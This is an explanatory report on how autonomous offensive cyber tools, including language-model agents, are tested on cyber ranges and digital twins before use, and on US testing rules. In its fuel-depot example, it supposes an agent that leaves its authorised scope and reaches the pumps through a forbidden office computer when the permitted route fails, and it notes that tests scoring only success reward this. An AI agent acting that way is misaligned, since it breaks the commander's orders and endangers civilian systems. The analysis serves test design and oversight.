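# Testing Autonomous Offensive Cyber Tools on Cyber Ranges and Digital Twins Before Use

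## What is tested, and what a test is supposed to show

An offensive cyber tool is software that gains access to another party's computer systems, or disrupts, alters or damages them. Before using one, an armed force can test it on a copy of the network it plans to attack, where a fault does no harm and the adversary doesn't see the test. Judging how well a good result on the copy predicts what will happen on the real network is much harder, especially when the tool is an AI agent that chooses its own steps.

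Software needs this kind of trial more than a bomb does because its effect often depends on many conditions at the target. *The Cyber Warfare Lexicon* (2009), a glossary for planners and testers from US Strategic Command, then the headquarters responsible for military information operations, uses the term "environmental dependencies" for conditions that must hold at the target before a weapon can take its designed action. A Mk 84 iron bomb has few of them, so it explodes with the same known force in a desert, a forest or a city. If planners have described a network wrongly, a cyber tool will probably do nothing there or fail to produce the effect the commander wanted, and it may be detected. Planners therefore have more to find out beforehand. The National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities* describes the intelligence needs of a successful cyberattack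 as usually high, and those of a physical attack as usually smaller.

### Three kinds of tool

In the simplest arrangement, an operator reads the target's output, decides on the next step and enters it, and the tool carries out only that step.

Fixed-logic malware runs without an operator, but it follows rules its developers wrote beforehand. The rules may branch, so that the program acts on one model of machine and lies dormant on every other. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, worked this way. Every branch is in the code before release, so testers can in principle list and try them all.

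An autonomous agent is software that chooses its own sequence of actions towards a goal, without a human approving each step. Many current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots. A surrounding program passes the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model reports success or reaches a limit on time or steps. Because each action can depend on earlier results, nobody can list all the possible sequences in advance.

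How much testers can learn from a single run depends on the kind of tool. With a hand-worked tool, they are testing the software and the person together, which is why USSTRATCOM counted trained and certified operators among the parts of a complete weapon system. Repeating a test of fixed-logic malware adds little because the same code runs under the same conditions. USSTRATCOM observed that if the first shot fails, a thousand more will generally fail too. An AI agent can take different routes on two runs against the same copy of a target, so testers see only a sample of what it does. This is partly because language models usually pick their output with some randomness, and partly because a small difference in one result changes everything the model reads afterwards. The Pentagon's current rules, in the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities*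 (2026), cover both code with AI decision logic and conventional attack software.

### An example network

A fictional fuel depot has a network with three parts. The office has thirty desktop computers, which staff use to read email and take orders. The server room has a login server, a file server and a plant-data server, which stores readings from the pumps. The plant controller is a small industrial computer that starts and stops the fuel pumps. It can receive instructions from two machines, the plant-data server and one engineer's computer in the office.

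A commander wants the fuel pumps stopped for six hours, with no lasting damage. The attackers already have access to the plant-data server. Their orders allow them to touch only that server and the controller, because the office also handles civilian customers. This permission is the operation's scope, meaning the systems it is authorised to touch and the actions it is authorised to take.

### Ranges, simulations, emulations and twins

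A cyber range is a closed network of real or virtual machines on which people can run attacks and defences safely. Braje's *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges* describes a range at its most basic as racks of hardware that staff can rearrange into almost any network layout. Operators typically cut a range off from the internet so that a test cannot damage live systems. This leaves the range with no traffic at first, so staff must generate all of it, including emails between virtual users.

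A test can use a simulation or an emulation of the depot. A simulation computes what a network would do without running the network's actual software. For example, a program might represent each office computer as a point with a few properties and calculate which points a fault would reach. An emulation runs the real software, usually on virtual machines, so the depot's login server on the range would be the same product with the same settings as the original. Builders can also include real hardware, such as a plant controller. Many writers call all of these "simulated", so readers cannot tell from the word alone whether any real software was running.

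"Digital twin" is defined even more loosely. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (Voas, Mell and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition, though it quotes an industry consortium that describes a representation "synchronized at a specified frequency and fidelity". The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) treats as central a two-way exchange in which data from the real object update the model and the model informs decisions about the object. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) wrote a stricter definition, which was announced in *Digital twin definition* (2025) and appears in full in the UK government's *Digital Twin (official)* (2025). Under that definition, a twin is tied to one known object, matches it to a known tolerance, and comes with a stated validation envelope (the range of conditions in which the match holds)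 and a list of assumptions. A twin of a car's brakes need not model a collision, provided that the list records the omission.

The definitions share the idea that a digital twin is a copy of one particular system, kept up to date with data from that system. The depot's owner could build one. An attacker would need a steady feed of data from inside the depot, and Dwyer, Moog and colleagues (2023), in *On the Use and Strategic Implications of Cyber Ranges in Military Contexts*, point out that attackers may be able to get detailed knowledge of an adversary's network only by already being present in it. The British definition also allows a "disconnected" twin, which matched its object until the data stopped and has since run on simulated inputs. A copy of the depot built from last month's intelligence qualifies only if it matched the depot at that time. Otherwise it is an emulation, however detailed,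 and the attackers cannot tell how much the depot has since come to differ from it.

Fidelity is how closely a copy matches the target in the respects that affect the result. Those respects depend on what is being tested, so a copy has no single fidelity score. The National Academies ask that a model be fit for its purpose, and define validation as checking its accuracy for its intended uses. An emulation of the depot with the right controller and pump software may be excellent for finding out whether the fuel pumps stop, but it is useless for finding out what else stops if it omits everything else wired to the controller. The transfer gap is the difference between a tool's behaviour on the copy and its behaviour on the real system. A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions within which testers have shown that it behaves as intended.

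### Four claims

A commander who asks whether a tool "works" may have any of four claims in mind, and they call for different observations.

| Claim | At the depot | What testers have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| The tool runs | The software starts on the plant-data server and performs its functions | Each function in the developer's specification |
| It has the intended effect on this target | The fuel pumps stop for six hours, then restart | The state of the pumps |
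| It stays in scope | Nothing touches the office or the other servers | Every action on every machine, for the whole run |
| It causes no serious collateral effect | Nobody and nothing outside the target suffers | Everything that depends on the target, including things the planners have never heard of |

A cyber tool can run without having the intended effect, and this already causes trouble. A developer can document what functions a tool performs, but its effect also depends on the target network. USSTRATCOM warned planners against reading an "implied warranty of effect" into a tool's label. A manufacturing defect is a likely cause when an iron bomb fails to explode, but the developer is not to blame when a cyber tool fails because nobody checked the assumptions it was built on against the target.

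USSTRATCOM reserved the term "collateral effects" for harm to people and objects that are not lawful targets, and suggested "consequences" for outcomes that planners had not foreseen. For testing, it is more useful to define collateral effects broadly as any unintended effects on systems or people other than the target, foreseen or not, because finding the unforeseen ones is much of the reason to test.

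Showing that a tool runs and has its intended effect provides little evidence about whether it stays in scope or avoids collateral harm. This is partly because one action, or a few together, can be enough to produce the effect, such as stopping the pumps, while staying in scope requires every action to remain within the permitted systems. A long run with many detours can still succeed, but each detour is another chance to leave those systems.

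The boundary of the copy also matters. Builders copy the target, but collateral effects fall, by definition, on something else. Suppose the depot's controller also runs the pump for the fire sprinklers, and nobody on the planning staff knows it. On the range, the fuel pumps stop and the log shows no collateral effects, because the range doesn't include the sprinklers. The test is judged a success, but when the tool is used at the depot, the sprinklers lose their water supply.

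Cyberattacks also do much of their damage indirectly. The National Academies judged that indirect effects usually matter more than direct ones in cyberattack, unlike in physical attack. USSTRATCOM drew this as a chain in which a tool causes a first effect, which leads to a second and then a third. The third is the effect the commander wanted, but two unplanned outcomes occur with it. USSTRATCOM added that the operator may have no way to know about some of these outcomes. A test that ends when the pumps stop would miss the unplanned outcomes that follow.

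An agent with less restraint can succeed more often. If the route through the plant-data server fails, an agent that switches to the engineer's computer will stop the pumps more often than one that gives up, but each extra success breaks the order. Testers who record only whether the pumps stopped will therefore prefer the agent that breaks the order.

Precise targeting can make a tool more effective while limiting its effects elsewhere, because a tool with very particular dependencies is likely to do nothing on machines that lack them. Dwyer and colleagues argue similarly that detailed knowledge of a target makes an operation more effective and could also help prevent collateral damage. But to show that a tool stays inert elsewhere, testers have to run it on networks that resemble the target but are not the target, so success on the copy of the depot's network is not enough. The argument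 from precise targeting is also weakest for agents, whose main appeal is that they can handle networks their developers never saw.

### Developmental test, operational test, rehearsal

A developmental test, usually done while the tool is still being built, checks whether the tool meets its technical specification. The results are mostly evidence of whether the tool runs.

An operational test is meant to show whether the tool works for its real users in realistic conditions. For tests of cybersecurity at this stage, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires representative users and an operationally representative environment, which may include network administrators, the help desk and cyber threats. An equivalent test of an offensive tool needs the operators who will use it, and target networks with people working on them and defenders watching.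 Such a test can show that the tool tends to stop pumps at sites like the depot, but not that it will stop the pumps at this particular depot.

A rehearsal is practice of one planned operation on a copy of its target. In a statement that Dwyer and colleagues quote, US Cyber Command listed mission rehearsals among the uses of the National Cyber Range, the US military's main facility of this kind. Rehearsal is the only one of the three that addresses the particular target, but it is meant to prepare people and timing, and a team that has practised until everything goes smoothly has not measured how often the operation would go wrong. Time is also short. USSTRATCOM noted that a tool may be developed, used and abandoned within months or weeks, and expected that people would often be tempted to skip the full process.

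### Three obstacles

Copies differ from targets even when the builders know exactly what they are copying. Braje gives an example from Lincoln Laboratory, the US military research centre that built the range tools. Google and Yahoo will not hand over their webmail software, so the laboratory substituted an open-source mail program and modelled how people use it. The resulting traffic is similar to the real traffic but not identical. The laboratory's virtual users work real applications, which makes the copy more realistic but reduces the size of the network that the same hardware can support. At the depot, the builders cannot obtain the plant-data server's database program, so they install a similar one that answers faster. The tool therefore finishes before the nightly backup begins on the copy, but on the real server it is only halfway through when the backup locks the files.

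The target's configuration is also partly unknown, and spending more on the range does not solve this. Dwyer and colleagues argue that knowing which model of industrial controller a site uses is unlikely to be enough without knowing how engineers have connected and set it up, sometimes down to the suppliers of individual components. Defences can be just as hard to discover. USSTRATCOM worked through a case in which a tool works as intended, but a reporting mechanism the attackers did not know about alerts the other side. The depot's planners know the make of the controller but not that a contractor wired the sprinkler pump to it. Their copy has no pump, so even a thousand clean runs would not reduce the risk from that connection.

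Finally, an agent adapts to what it finds. When fixed-logic malware encounters a condition its developers did not expect, it usually stalls or fails to produce the intended effect. An agent tries something else, so a small error in the copy can change the whole sequence of actions that follows. USSTRATCOM identified a similar problem in 2009 with human operators who altered a tool in the middle of an operation. It objected that the altered tool needed new tests and a new evaluation, which people in a hurry might skip. Its remedy was to build in the likely adjustments beforehand so that the original tests would cover them, but this requires someone to be able to list the adjustments. In every run on the copy of the depot, the agent reaches the controller through the plant-data server, but on the day of the operation that server rejects the instruction and the agent goes through the engineer's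 computer in the office instead.

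## How a copy of a target network is built and used for rehearsal

Planners who want to rehearse the attack on the fuel depot have to build their copy of its network from outside, using whatever intelligence they can collect. Few public documents explain how armed forces do this. *Developing Simulated Cyber Attack Scenarios Against Virtualized Adversary Networks* (Aybar, 2017) is one of the more detailed accounts. It is a master's thesis by a Navy lieutenant at the US Naval Postgraduate School, sponsored by Marine Forces Cyber Command. Aybar wrote that forces often carried out offensive cyber operations without being able to test them first on a realistic model of the adversary's network.

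### Gathering intelligence

Builders need to know how the network is laid out, what hardware and software each machine uses, and which defences protect it. Aybar adds the physical security of the site, such as locks and keycards. Some of this information is in public records, but the rest has to come from spies, intercepted communications or a technical survey of the network.

Any of these facts can go out of date. The depot's layout may stay the same for years, but its owner updates the software every month. Suppose the planners learn in March which database program the plant-data server runs, the owner replaces it in April, and the team rehearses in May. The tool works in every rehearsal but does nothing at the depot, because the copy still runs the old program.

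Builders never get some other facts about the target network, and Aybar notes that they have to fill such gaps with assumptions, which could significantly weaken the model. Once a guess is in the copy, it looks the same as a fact, so builders need a list of the source and date of each setting. A wrong setting usually makes a tool fail, but if the copy is missing a connection, like the one to the depot's sprinkler pump, the tool can succeed and also do harm.

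### Choosing what to copy

With limited hardware, builders must give up either detail or size, and Aybar warns that both choices carry significant risk. Aybar's thesis used a test network of eight virtual Windows computers, each with 2 gigabytes of memory and 34 gigabytes of storage. The US military's National Cyber Range could represent networks of up to 40,000 nodes, according to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range*, a Pentagon web page from the mid-2010s. If each node were a computer like those in the thesis, a network that size would need 80,000 gigabytes of memory and almost 1.4 million gigabytes of storage, though a node can be much simpler than a full Windows computer.

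Builders save resources by using stubs, small programs that stand in for machines and give fixed replies. At the depot, they might copy the plant-data server and the controller in full but use stubs for the office computers, since the orders forbid touching them.

This is reasonable for fixed-logic malware, because its developers know which machines it will contact, but it can invalidate a test of an AI agent. If the engineer's computer is a stub that refuses every login, the agent cannot use it to reach the controller, however often it tries. The testers then see in the log that the agent never got into the office, and they may conclude that it obeys its orders. To test whether an agent stays in scope, builders have to make the forbidden machines work well enough for the agent to misuse them.

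### Finding rare hardware

Office computers are easy to imitate with virtual machines, but industrial equipment is not. *Downrange* (Cary, 2022), a survey of Chinese cyber ranges for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that ranges for industrial systems often include real industrial hardware, which makes their tests more accurate. Rebuilding one specific network with real hardware costs more, and Cary describes it as uncommon. According to press reports, the developers of Stuxnet built a similar replica with centrifuges at Dimona in Israel. The National Cyber Range let customers plug their own equipment into a test network as a "black box" without the range needing a new security approval.

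The copy has to match the machinery as well as the controller and its settings. A new pump on the range stops for six hours and restarts without trouble, but the depot's pump is twenty years old and its seals fail when it stands idle. The rehearsal therefore misses the lasting damage that the commander asked to avoid.

### Imitating users, traffic and defenders

Aybar asks for ordinary background traffic on the copy because it can cause bottlenecks and make services unavailable, and a tool has to cope with both. The traffic also has to match the time of the operation. If builders model a busy Tuesday afternoon and the operation runs on a Saturday night, tool activity that blended into other traffic on the range may be the only activity on the depot's network.

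The people defending the network are the hardest part to copy. Attackers may not know what kind of intrusion detection the target uses, or whether it has set up decoys or employs specialists who search for intruders. Aybar points out that defenders' skill varies from person to person and over the course of a day or a week. Builders can approximate the defenders and their tools, but they have little to check the approximation against.

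Aybar's test network shows how the purpose of a test affects these choices. It had default settings and a permissive firewall because a blocked connection would have made a working module look broken. This was sensible for checking whether the modules ran, but in a rehearsal the same settings would hide one of the most likely causes of failure in the real operation.

### Running, recording and resetting

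The National Cyber Range shows how a large facility organises the rest of the work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed it between 2009 and 2012 and handed it to the Test Resource Management Center, which has expanded it into the National Cyber Range Complex. Customers first meet the range's engineers to agree on a written specification. Staff build the network from it, run the event while sensors collect data, write a report and wipe every machine. In the mid-2010s the range could host four separate tests at once, at different levels of secrecy.

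Most of the tests named in slides by the National Cyber Range (2016) concerned the US military's own equipment, such as the P-8A patrol aircraft, whose owners can tell the builders exactly how it is set up. The slides also list six offensive test events, by code name only. The specification for an offensive test comes from intelligence about someone else's network, so if that intelligence is wrong, the copy will be wrong even if the staff follow the specification exactly.

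The customer also chooses which data to collect, so a team interested only in the pumps may get a report that omits any trouble on the login server.

Resetting matters because traces of one run can change the next. A file left on the plant-data server might show an agent the route that worked an hour earlier, so its second run would look better than its first even if the agent were no more capable. Testers also have to clear the agent's own notes. The National Cyber Range reported that automation had cut timelines from weeks or months to hours or days, reduced human error and made tests easier to repeat. Faster building also keeps the copy more current, since one that takes two months to build is at least two months old when the first run starts.

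Repeated runs can address some of the gaps in the intelligence. Aybar proposes an automated system that runs the same attack many times, changing an unknown setting of the target each time, instead of relying on one guess. The number of versions grows quickly. If the depot has six unknown settings with four possible values each, the system must test 4⁶ = 4,096 versions. At fifteen minutes for each run and reset, this would take about 43 days on one copy, or just over two days on twenty copies in parallel. An agent that behaves differently from run to run might need ten runs on each version, which would take the twenty copies about three weeks.

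Aybar suggests placing more confidence in attacks that succeed against more versions of the network. This is useful, but the share of versions in which a tool succeeds is not its chance of success at the target. Suppose the controller's software has four versions and the tool works on three. If the planners think there is a 70% chance that the depot uses the fourth, the tool has only a 30% chance of working, although it succeeded on 75% of the versions. The method also covers only the unknowns that someone has thought of.

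### Expedition Cloud

The most direct public evidence that a state prepares attacks this way comes from a leak. Malware infected a Chinese software developer's personal device, and files apparently taken from it turned up on an unsecured server. The files describe Expedition Cloud, a training platform developed by the Chinese company CyberPeace. Independent experts told Recorded Future News, for its report *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure*, that they were highly confident the files were authentic because of their volume, complexity and variety.

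According to the files, attackers use the platform to practise on replicas of "the real network environments" of China's main opponents around the South China Sea and Indochina. The replicas cover power, energy transmission, transport and smart-home systems. In an exercise, a reconnaissance group maps the replica and looks for ways in. An attack group then uses the map to choose a route and attack. The platform records network traffic, system activity and the operators' decisions so that analysts can replay the exercise and compare teams or runs. The developers consider these logs the main product of a rehearsal, more important than any skill the operators gain.

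The reconnaissance group can find only what the builders put in the copy, so any machine that Chinese intelligence missed is also missing from the map. The exercise measures how well the group works, but it cannot reveal anything new about the real power company.

Recorded Future News found no specified role for defenders, but NetAskari's *Critical strike*, the first report on this set of files, reproduces a design overview that lists "red/blue team confrontations", in which one side attacks and the other defends. Both accounts can be right if the platform supports several kinds of exercise and its owners evaluate only the attackers. A team that rehearses without defenders can learn from the logs which route was quickest, but will find little evidence there about which route a defender would have noticed.

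The two accounts also differ on who commissioned the platform. Recorded Future News reports that the files do not identify which state body ordered it. The experts it consulted thought a unit of the Chinese military or a regional office of one of the two security ministries could have done so, and CyberPeace might have sold the platform to several customers. NetAskari names the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. The blog's evidence includes a contact list for one of the ministry's research departments and an internet address once linked to a provincial police bureau. This makes the ministry a plausible client, but the written requirements have no letterhead or signature.

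NetAskari describes a library of templates for building environments that closely resemble the adversaries' infrastructure. A template of a typical power company is enough for training, but a rehearsal in the strict sense requires a copy of the specific company the attackers plan to enter. Neither account names a particular site that CyberPeace copied or gives a measurement of how closely any replica matches a real network. The files do not state mission objectives either.

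Allar Vallaots, the chief operating officer of the Estonian range CR14, inferred from the platform's design that it is used for rehearsal. The platform strictly separates its internal systems from the simulated outside world, which Vallaots took as a sign that its users bring classified material or operational tools. The separation is good evidence of secrecy but weaker evidence of rehearsal, because a team training with secret tools on an invented network would also want it.

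### Other Chinese ranges

Expedition Cloud fits a pattern Cary described four years earlier. Nineteen of China's 34 provinces had built or were building cyber ranges, and Cary examined five ranges with ties to the military or security services. One, in Guiyang, can emulate industrial hardware and supports what a government-linked magazine called national offensive and defensive exercises. Another belongs to a state-owned aerospace company, which let civilian teams practise attacking and defending space systems. Cary could not determine whether the satellites in that exercise were real or simulated.

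The survey also describes an idea close to Expedition Cloud from 2018, when Li Jianhua, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argued that the ability to recreate networks quickly was critically important and could help plan attacks. In 2022 Cary could only warn that defenders might one day face attacks practised on replicas of their networks. When the leaked files appeared, Cary told Recorded Future News that foreign analysts had never before seen Chinese documents explicitly describe the targeting of foreign networks.

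Chinese policymakers also promote "digital twin ranges", which reproduce a city's network so that its defenders can train on the copy. The builders work for the network's owner and can ask for its settings, but Cary was not sure that Chengdu's range was complete enough to count as a digital twin. Integrity Tech is a leading builder of these city ranges. *Simulation Meets Reality*, by Danowski and Benincasa, discusses it as one of three Chinese providers of range services that the US government sanctioned or indicted in late 2024 and early 2025 over alleged support for or links to malicious hacking groups. A company that can copy its customers' networks could use the same engineering to copy a foreign one, but it would have to get the data without the owner's help.

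Most of this activity is training, which doesn't show whether a tool works. One project came closer to testing. Cary reports that in 2019 Guangzhou University and the Chinese military's Information Engineering University received money to develop a method for judging how effective malware is on a cyber range.

### AI agents at Crossed Swords 2026

NATO members and their partners have also begun to practise with AI agents at Crossed Swords, an annual exercise that the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence runs in Tallinn. *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from over 40 countries attended the session of 2 to 6 November 2026. According to *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (Fox and Lion, 2026), participants built, deployed and evaluated agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. They used Daybreak,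 an OpenAI programme that gives vetted users access to AI for security work. OpenAI’s *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* presents Daybreak as a programme for defenders, but *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the exercise as training for offensive operations.

This was a large step from the year before. Dall and Hladky, who directed the 2025 exercise, describe a first experiment in *Exercise Crossed Swords* (2025), in which military planners put questions to openly available language models on a server with limited computing power. The planners worked first without AI and then with it. The directors noted that results that would have taken hours to compile could arrive in seconds, though experts still had to check them for mistakes and gaps. Because the planners had already worked through the problem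 once, the AI's help is hard to separate from the benefit of practice.

An exercise like this can teach operators how agents behave and how to supervise them, but it provides poor evidence about any real target because the crisis is invented. It is also hard to repeat because hundreds of people react to one another for five days, so nobody can restore the starting conditions and run the same agent again.

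### The case for rehearsal

Advocates of rehearsal expect it to reduce the time attackers spend inside the target. Cary told Recorded Future News that attackers first get into a network and study it, then leave to practise on a replica, and return knowing which devices they will find. They can then move quickly, which presumably gives defenders less time to notice them.

Vallaots argued that a team which measures every part of an attack can remove human error, and that AI could find attack routes much faster than people can. Both Vallaots and Cary saw the recorded exercises as a step towards automating attacks. Because each team faces the same network, analysts can also compare the recorded runs and see where one team did better. Aybar added that cyber operators and conventional forces need to practise their timing together. Soldiers already do this in a "rehearsal of concept", in which everyone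 walks through the plan in order.

These expectations are reasonable, but they come from expert judgement, not measured results, and they depend on the copy being accurate. A team that has practised one route fifty times will follow it quickly, but may be slower than an unrehearsed team to notice that something at the depot has changed. An agent trained on logs from a replica could have the same problem, because all its examples come from a copy of a network that may have since changed.

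A replica records the target as someone last observed it, so it can become outdated within months. If a tool depends on *n* settings on the target network, and each independently has a probability *p* of changing in any month, the probability that all of them are unchanged after *t* months is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). With twenty settings and a 2% monthly chance of change, this is about 67% after one month and 30% after three, however many times the team has rehearsed. These numbers are invented, and in practice a single upgrade often changes several settings at once, which makes it more likely that nothing has changed than the formula suggests. Some changes also won't affect the tool.

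The attackers can update the replica only by observing the depot again. If this requires entering the network, they spend some of the time on the target that rehearsal was supposed to save, and they risk alerting the defenders before the operation begins. They could instead check the most important settings just before acting. For fixed-logic malware, the developers can list what to check, but an agent may need settings on a route that it never took on the replica, so the planners cannot know whether their list is complete.

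## What United States rules require and what Pentagon testers have found

In the United States, a commander needs more than a successful rehearsal before sending a cyber weapon against a target like the depot. The Department of War's Instruction 3600.03, in force since 15 July 2026, lists what testers must examine before American forces use such a weapon and names the commanders who may skip parts of the list. Years before the instruction came out, the Pentagon's testing office complained that most offensive tools got no realistic testing.

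### Which tools the rules cover

The instruction applies to "cyberspace effects and enabling capabilities". These include tools that disrupt or destroy, tools that prepare for this by gaining access or collecting information, and the platforms from which operators launch attacks. They also include any code whose decision logic, including AI logic, causes an attack effect. A military agent sent to stop the depot's fuel pumps would therefore need testing under the instruction.

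The rules cover operations under Title 10, the part of US law that governs the armed forces. They exclude the National Security Agency's tools for intercepting communications and, in most cases, activities under separate intelligence laws. The same agent might therefore need one set of tests before it stops the pumps for a military commander and a different set, or none, before it spies on the depot for an intelligence agency.

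Two more exclusions fit AI agents badly. Unmodified, publicly available software falls outside the rules, and so do tactics, including those that rely on programs already installed on the target. Excluding tactics makes sense when a person chooses them, because they belong to the operator's training and not to the tool, but an agent chooses its own while it runs. Suppose a contractor takes a public language model, leaves it unchanged and writes a short program that passes its commands to the plant-data server. That program is new code and clearly needs testing, but read literally, the exclusions leave out both the model that makes the decisions and the tactics it chooses. The clause on AI logic supports covering them, and a sensible tester would examine the whole assembly, but the wording doesn't settle the matter.

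### A "measurable degree of confidence"

Commanders are supposed to get a "consistent measurable degree of confidence" that the tool performs as designed and that it will give them the capability they need in the real environment. Developmental tests mostly address the first point and operational tests the second.

The instruction gives testers no scale for measuring confidence. It sets no pass mark or minimum number of runs, and it doesn't specify how closely a copy must match its target. The standards and metrics are in a companion guidebook from August 2024, on a website restricted to authorised people. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "measurable" means a probability, a rating or a count of completed tests.

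"Consistent" is easier to interpret. The Department of War wants every service to accept the others' test results, so that the Navy can borrow an Army tool without repeating the Army's tests. Shared criteria should make results easier to compare, though not more accurate.

### What testers must examine

The framework has 23 "test considerations", including combat assessment, which has three parts. Many, such as reliability, maintainability, training and usability, would also apply to a truck or a radio. Others are more specific to software, such as "co-optability", which covers the risk that somebody else takes and reuses the tool and the effort this would require. Unlike a bomb, which destroys itself when it works, a program left on the depot's server may fall into the owner's hands intact. Testers also consider whether the other side could notice the tool and whether anyone could trace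 it to its makers.

A table marks where testers might be able to observe each consideration. "Blue space" is the part of cyberspace that the United States and its partners protect, and the "high side" is a sealed-off enclave within it. "Red space" belongs to an adversary, and "gray space" is everything else. Some of the four claims from the depot example match the framework better than others.

| Claim | Closest considerations | Where testers might observe them |
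|---|---|---|
| The tool runs | Performance, reliability | All four areas |
| It has the intended effect on this target | Battle damage assessment | Red space only |
| It stays in scope | None by name; command and control, misuse and safety come closest | All four areas |
| It causes no serious collateral effect | Collateral damage assessment | Blue, gray and red space |

The second row implies that only the adversary's own network can show what damage an attack did there. A range can still provide an estimate, and the table marks a related item, munitions effectiveness, as observable everywhere. The instruction doesn't assign cyber ranges to any of the four areas, but a closed American range most resembles the high side, which has no mark for battle damage, collateral damage or detectability. On that reading, a range test alone can't settle these three questions, which are among those a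 commander most wants answered.

Autonomy and learning have no row of their own, although the rules clearly apply to tools that use AI. Testers could examine some of these issues under other headings. For example, they could treat an agent that behaves differently from run to run as a reliability problem, and check under command and control whether operators can stop it. The restricted guidebook may go further, but the edition cited in the instruction is nearly two years older than the instruction. The instruction's references also omit the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

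The more worrying omission is staying in scope. An operator who enters every command can be told to keep out of the office computers, so staying in scope depends on training and discipline, but with an agent it depends on the tool itself. A test team could complete all 23 considerations on the depot's agent without counting how often it tried to enter the office computers, because none of the headings covers that.

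### When a tool needs new tests

Developers must report changes to a tool, assess the risk to the mission and recommend whether to test again. Changes in the target's environment count too, so developers must consider retesting if the depot's owner replaces the database program, even if the tool is unchanged. Each service's lead organisation for these tools decides whether to retest.

Retesting after a change works best when somebody knows that the change has happened. An agent's behaviour can change because its supplier updates the language model, an operator rewords its instructions or the agent reads notes from an earlier run. Testers might never finish if they had to start again after every such change, but the results on file could be out of date if none of these changes triggered a new test. The instruction leaves each service to decide in its standing guidance which changes require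 one.

### Who tests and who accepts the results

A developer, a contractor or a government team may carry out developmental tests. The lead organisation budgets for and oversees the work. The Department of War gives a military service's cyber command as an example of a suitable lead, so one headquarters could order a tool, supervise its testing and use it.

Independent evaluation is meant to guard against this. Evaluators must be able to judge independently whether a tool meets its requirements, and must document the conditions in which it would fail. This documentation is the closest the rules come to requiring an operating envelope, and a commander may learn more from it than from a passing result. For example, if evaluators record that a tool fails when the controller runs software older than version 4, the depot's planners know to find out which version the controller runs. Evaluators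 must also keep assessing a tool after its first use, with data from real operations.

Before finishing a test plan, the team assesses hazards, including any way the test might reach critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems. Test organisations should use the National Cyber Range Complex "whenever reasonable", and it is free for them to use.

The results go to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or field such as cyberspace. Separate "operational acceptance authorities" approve a tool's move from development to use. For programmes on an oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent tester, also approves the operational test plans and judges whether the testing was adequate. Many smaller offensive tools have not been on that list.

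Instruction 3600.03 adds to more general test rules and requires testers to follow the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.99 of December 2024. That manual covers realistic tests of survivability and lethality, and it absorbed older memoranda on cybersecurity testing. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), or Manual 5000.103, sets procedures for cyber testing during development. It took effect in February, but Instruction 3600.03, dated July, does not list it among its references.

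### Waivers and tailoring

In an emergency, combatant commanders may waive some, but not all, test considerations for an operation under their own authority. For an operation under Cyber Command's authority, they must ask its commander to approve a waiver.

The waiver application includes the reasons for urgency, the risk of using the tool untested, any earlier test results, a legal review and the requested length of the waiver, "which can be unlimited". Copies go to DOT&E and to the Pentagon's head of research and engineering.

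The "not all" limit is weak on its own, since a commander could waive 22 of the 23 considerations and still comply. Another clause forbids using waivers to bypass the framework, which should rule that out, but the Department of War does not say how many waivers amount to a bypass.

A waiver is supposed only to postpone tests. The lead organisation must still complete the skipped ones, though there is no deadline for doing so, record any unintended consequences and include them in an annual report. Suppose the commander waives the collateral damage assessment to attack the depot on Saturday, and testers finish it a month later. Their work may help the next commander who uses the tool, but it comes too late to prevent any damage to the depot's sprinklers.

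Testers can also shorten the list without a waiver. They may adapt the framework to the type of tool, the resources available and the urgency of the operation, and drop a consideration as not applicable if they write down a detailed reason. Some of this is necessary. A program that only collects information, for example, has no battle damage to assess. But a count of waivers would understate how much testers had left out. Tools approved before July 2026 keep their approval, and only new developments and new uses have to meet the new rules.

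### What the Pentagon's testers found, 2018 to 2021

US law requires DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, to test whether weapons are ready for combat before mass production and to send Congress an unclassified report each year. POGO, a watchdog group, says that before the office existed, troops received weapons such as the M16 rifle without adequate testing, and the weapons failed in combat. Most of what outsiders know about American tests of cyber weapons comes from DOT&E's annual reports. POGO saved copies after the Pentagon removed links to the reports from its website, which the Pentagon said it did to strengthen operational security.

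The office saw only a few offensive tests a year. C4ISRNET (2020), a defence news site, reports "more than 10" offensive events in fiscal 2018, more than a dozen in fiscal 2019 and seven in fiscal 2020. The technologies ranged from tactical devices for use against terrorists to advanced attacks combining cyber and electromagnetic methods against states. The drop is hard to interpret because fiscal 2020 included the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, and because an "event" could be a full assessment, a demonstration or the planning of cyberattacks during an exercise. The figures also do not show how many tools went untested.

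In fiscal 2020, the testers listed insufficient access to intelligence about targets and their defences as an obstacle. At least some of the information needed for a realistic test may therefore have existed elsewhere in the government without being available to the people building the test. In the depot example, an intelligence officer might have a wiring diagram showing the sprinkler pump that the range's builders weren't cleared to see. DOT&E made a related complaint a year later, when it blamed several communities within the department for problems in sharing information.

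The testers also lacked ranges for attacks delivered by Wi-Fi or other radio signals. A range of virtual machines and cables can show what a program does once it arrives, but not whether a signal from outside the fence gets through the depot's walls. The testers needed more expert help and "red teams" (specialists who play the adversary) that could imitate a major power. *Cyber Assessments*, DOT&E's own report for that year, describes the shortage of cyber expertise as chronic.

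The next report, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, covering fiscal 2021, stated more bluntly that the department kept developing offensive tools without formal operational testing. The office was testing a small subset of critical tools under realistic conditions, but many more did not receive such testing. The report warned that the tools that had not been tested this way might fail when needed, and that commanders would have less confidence in them.

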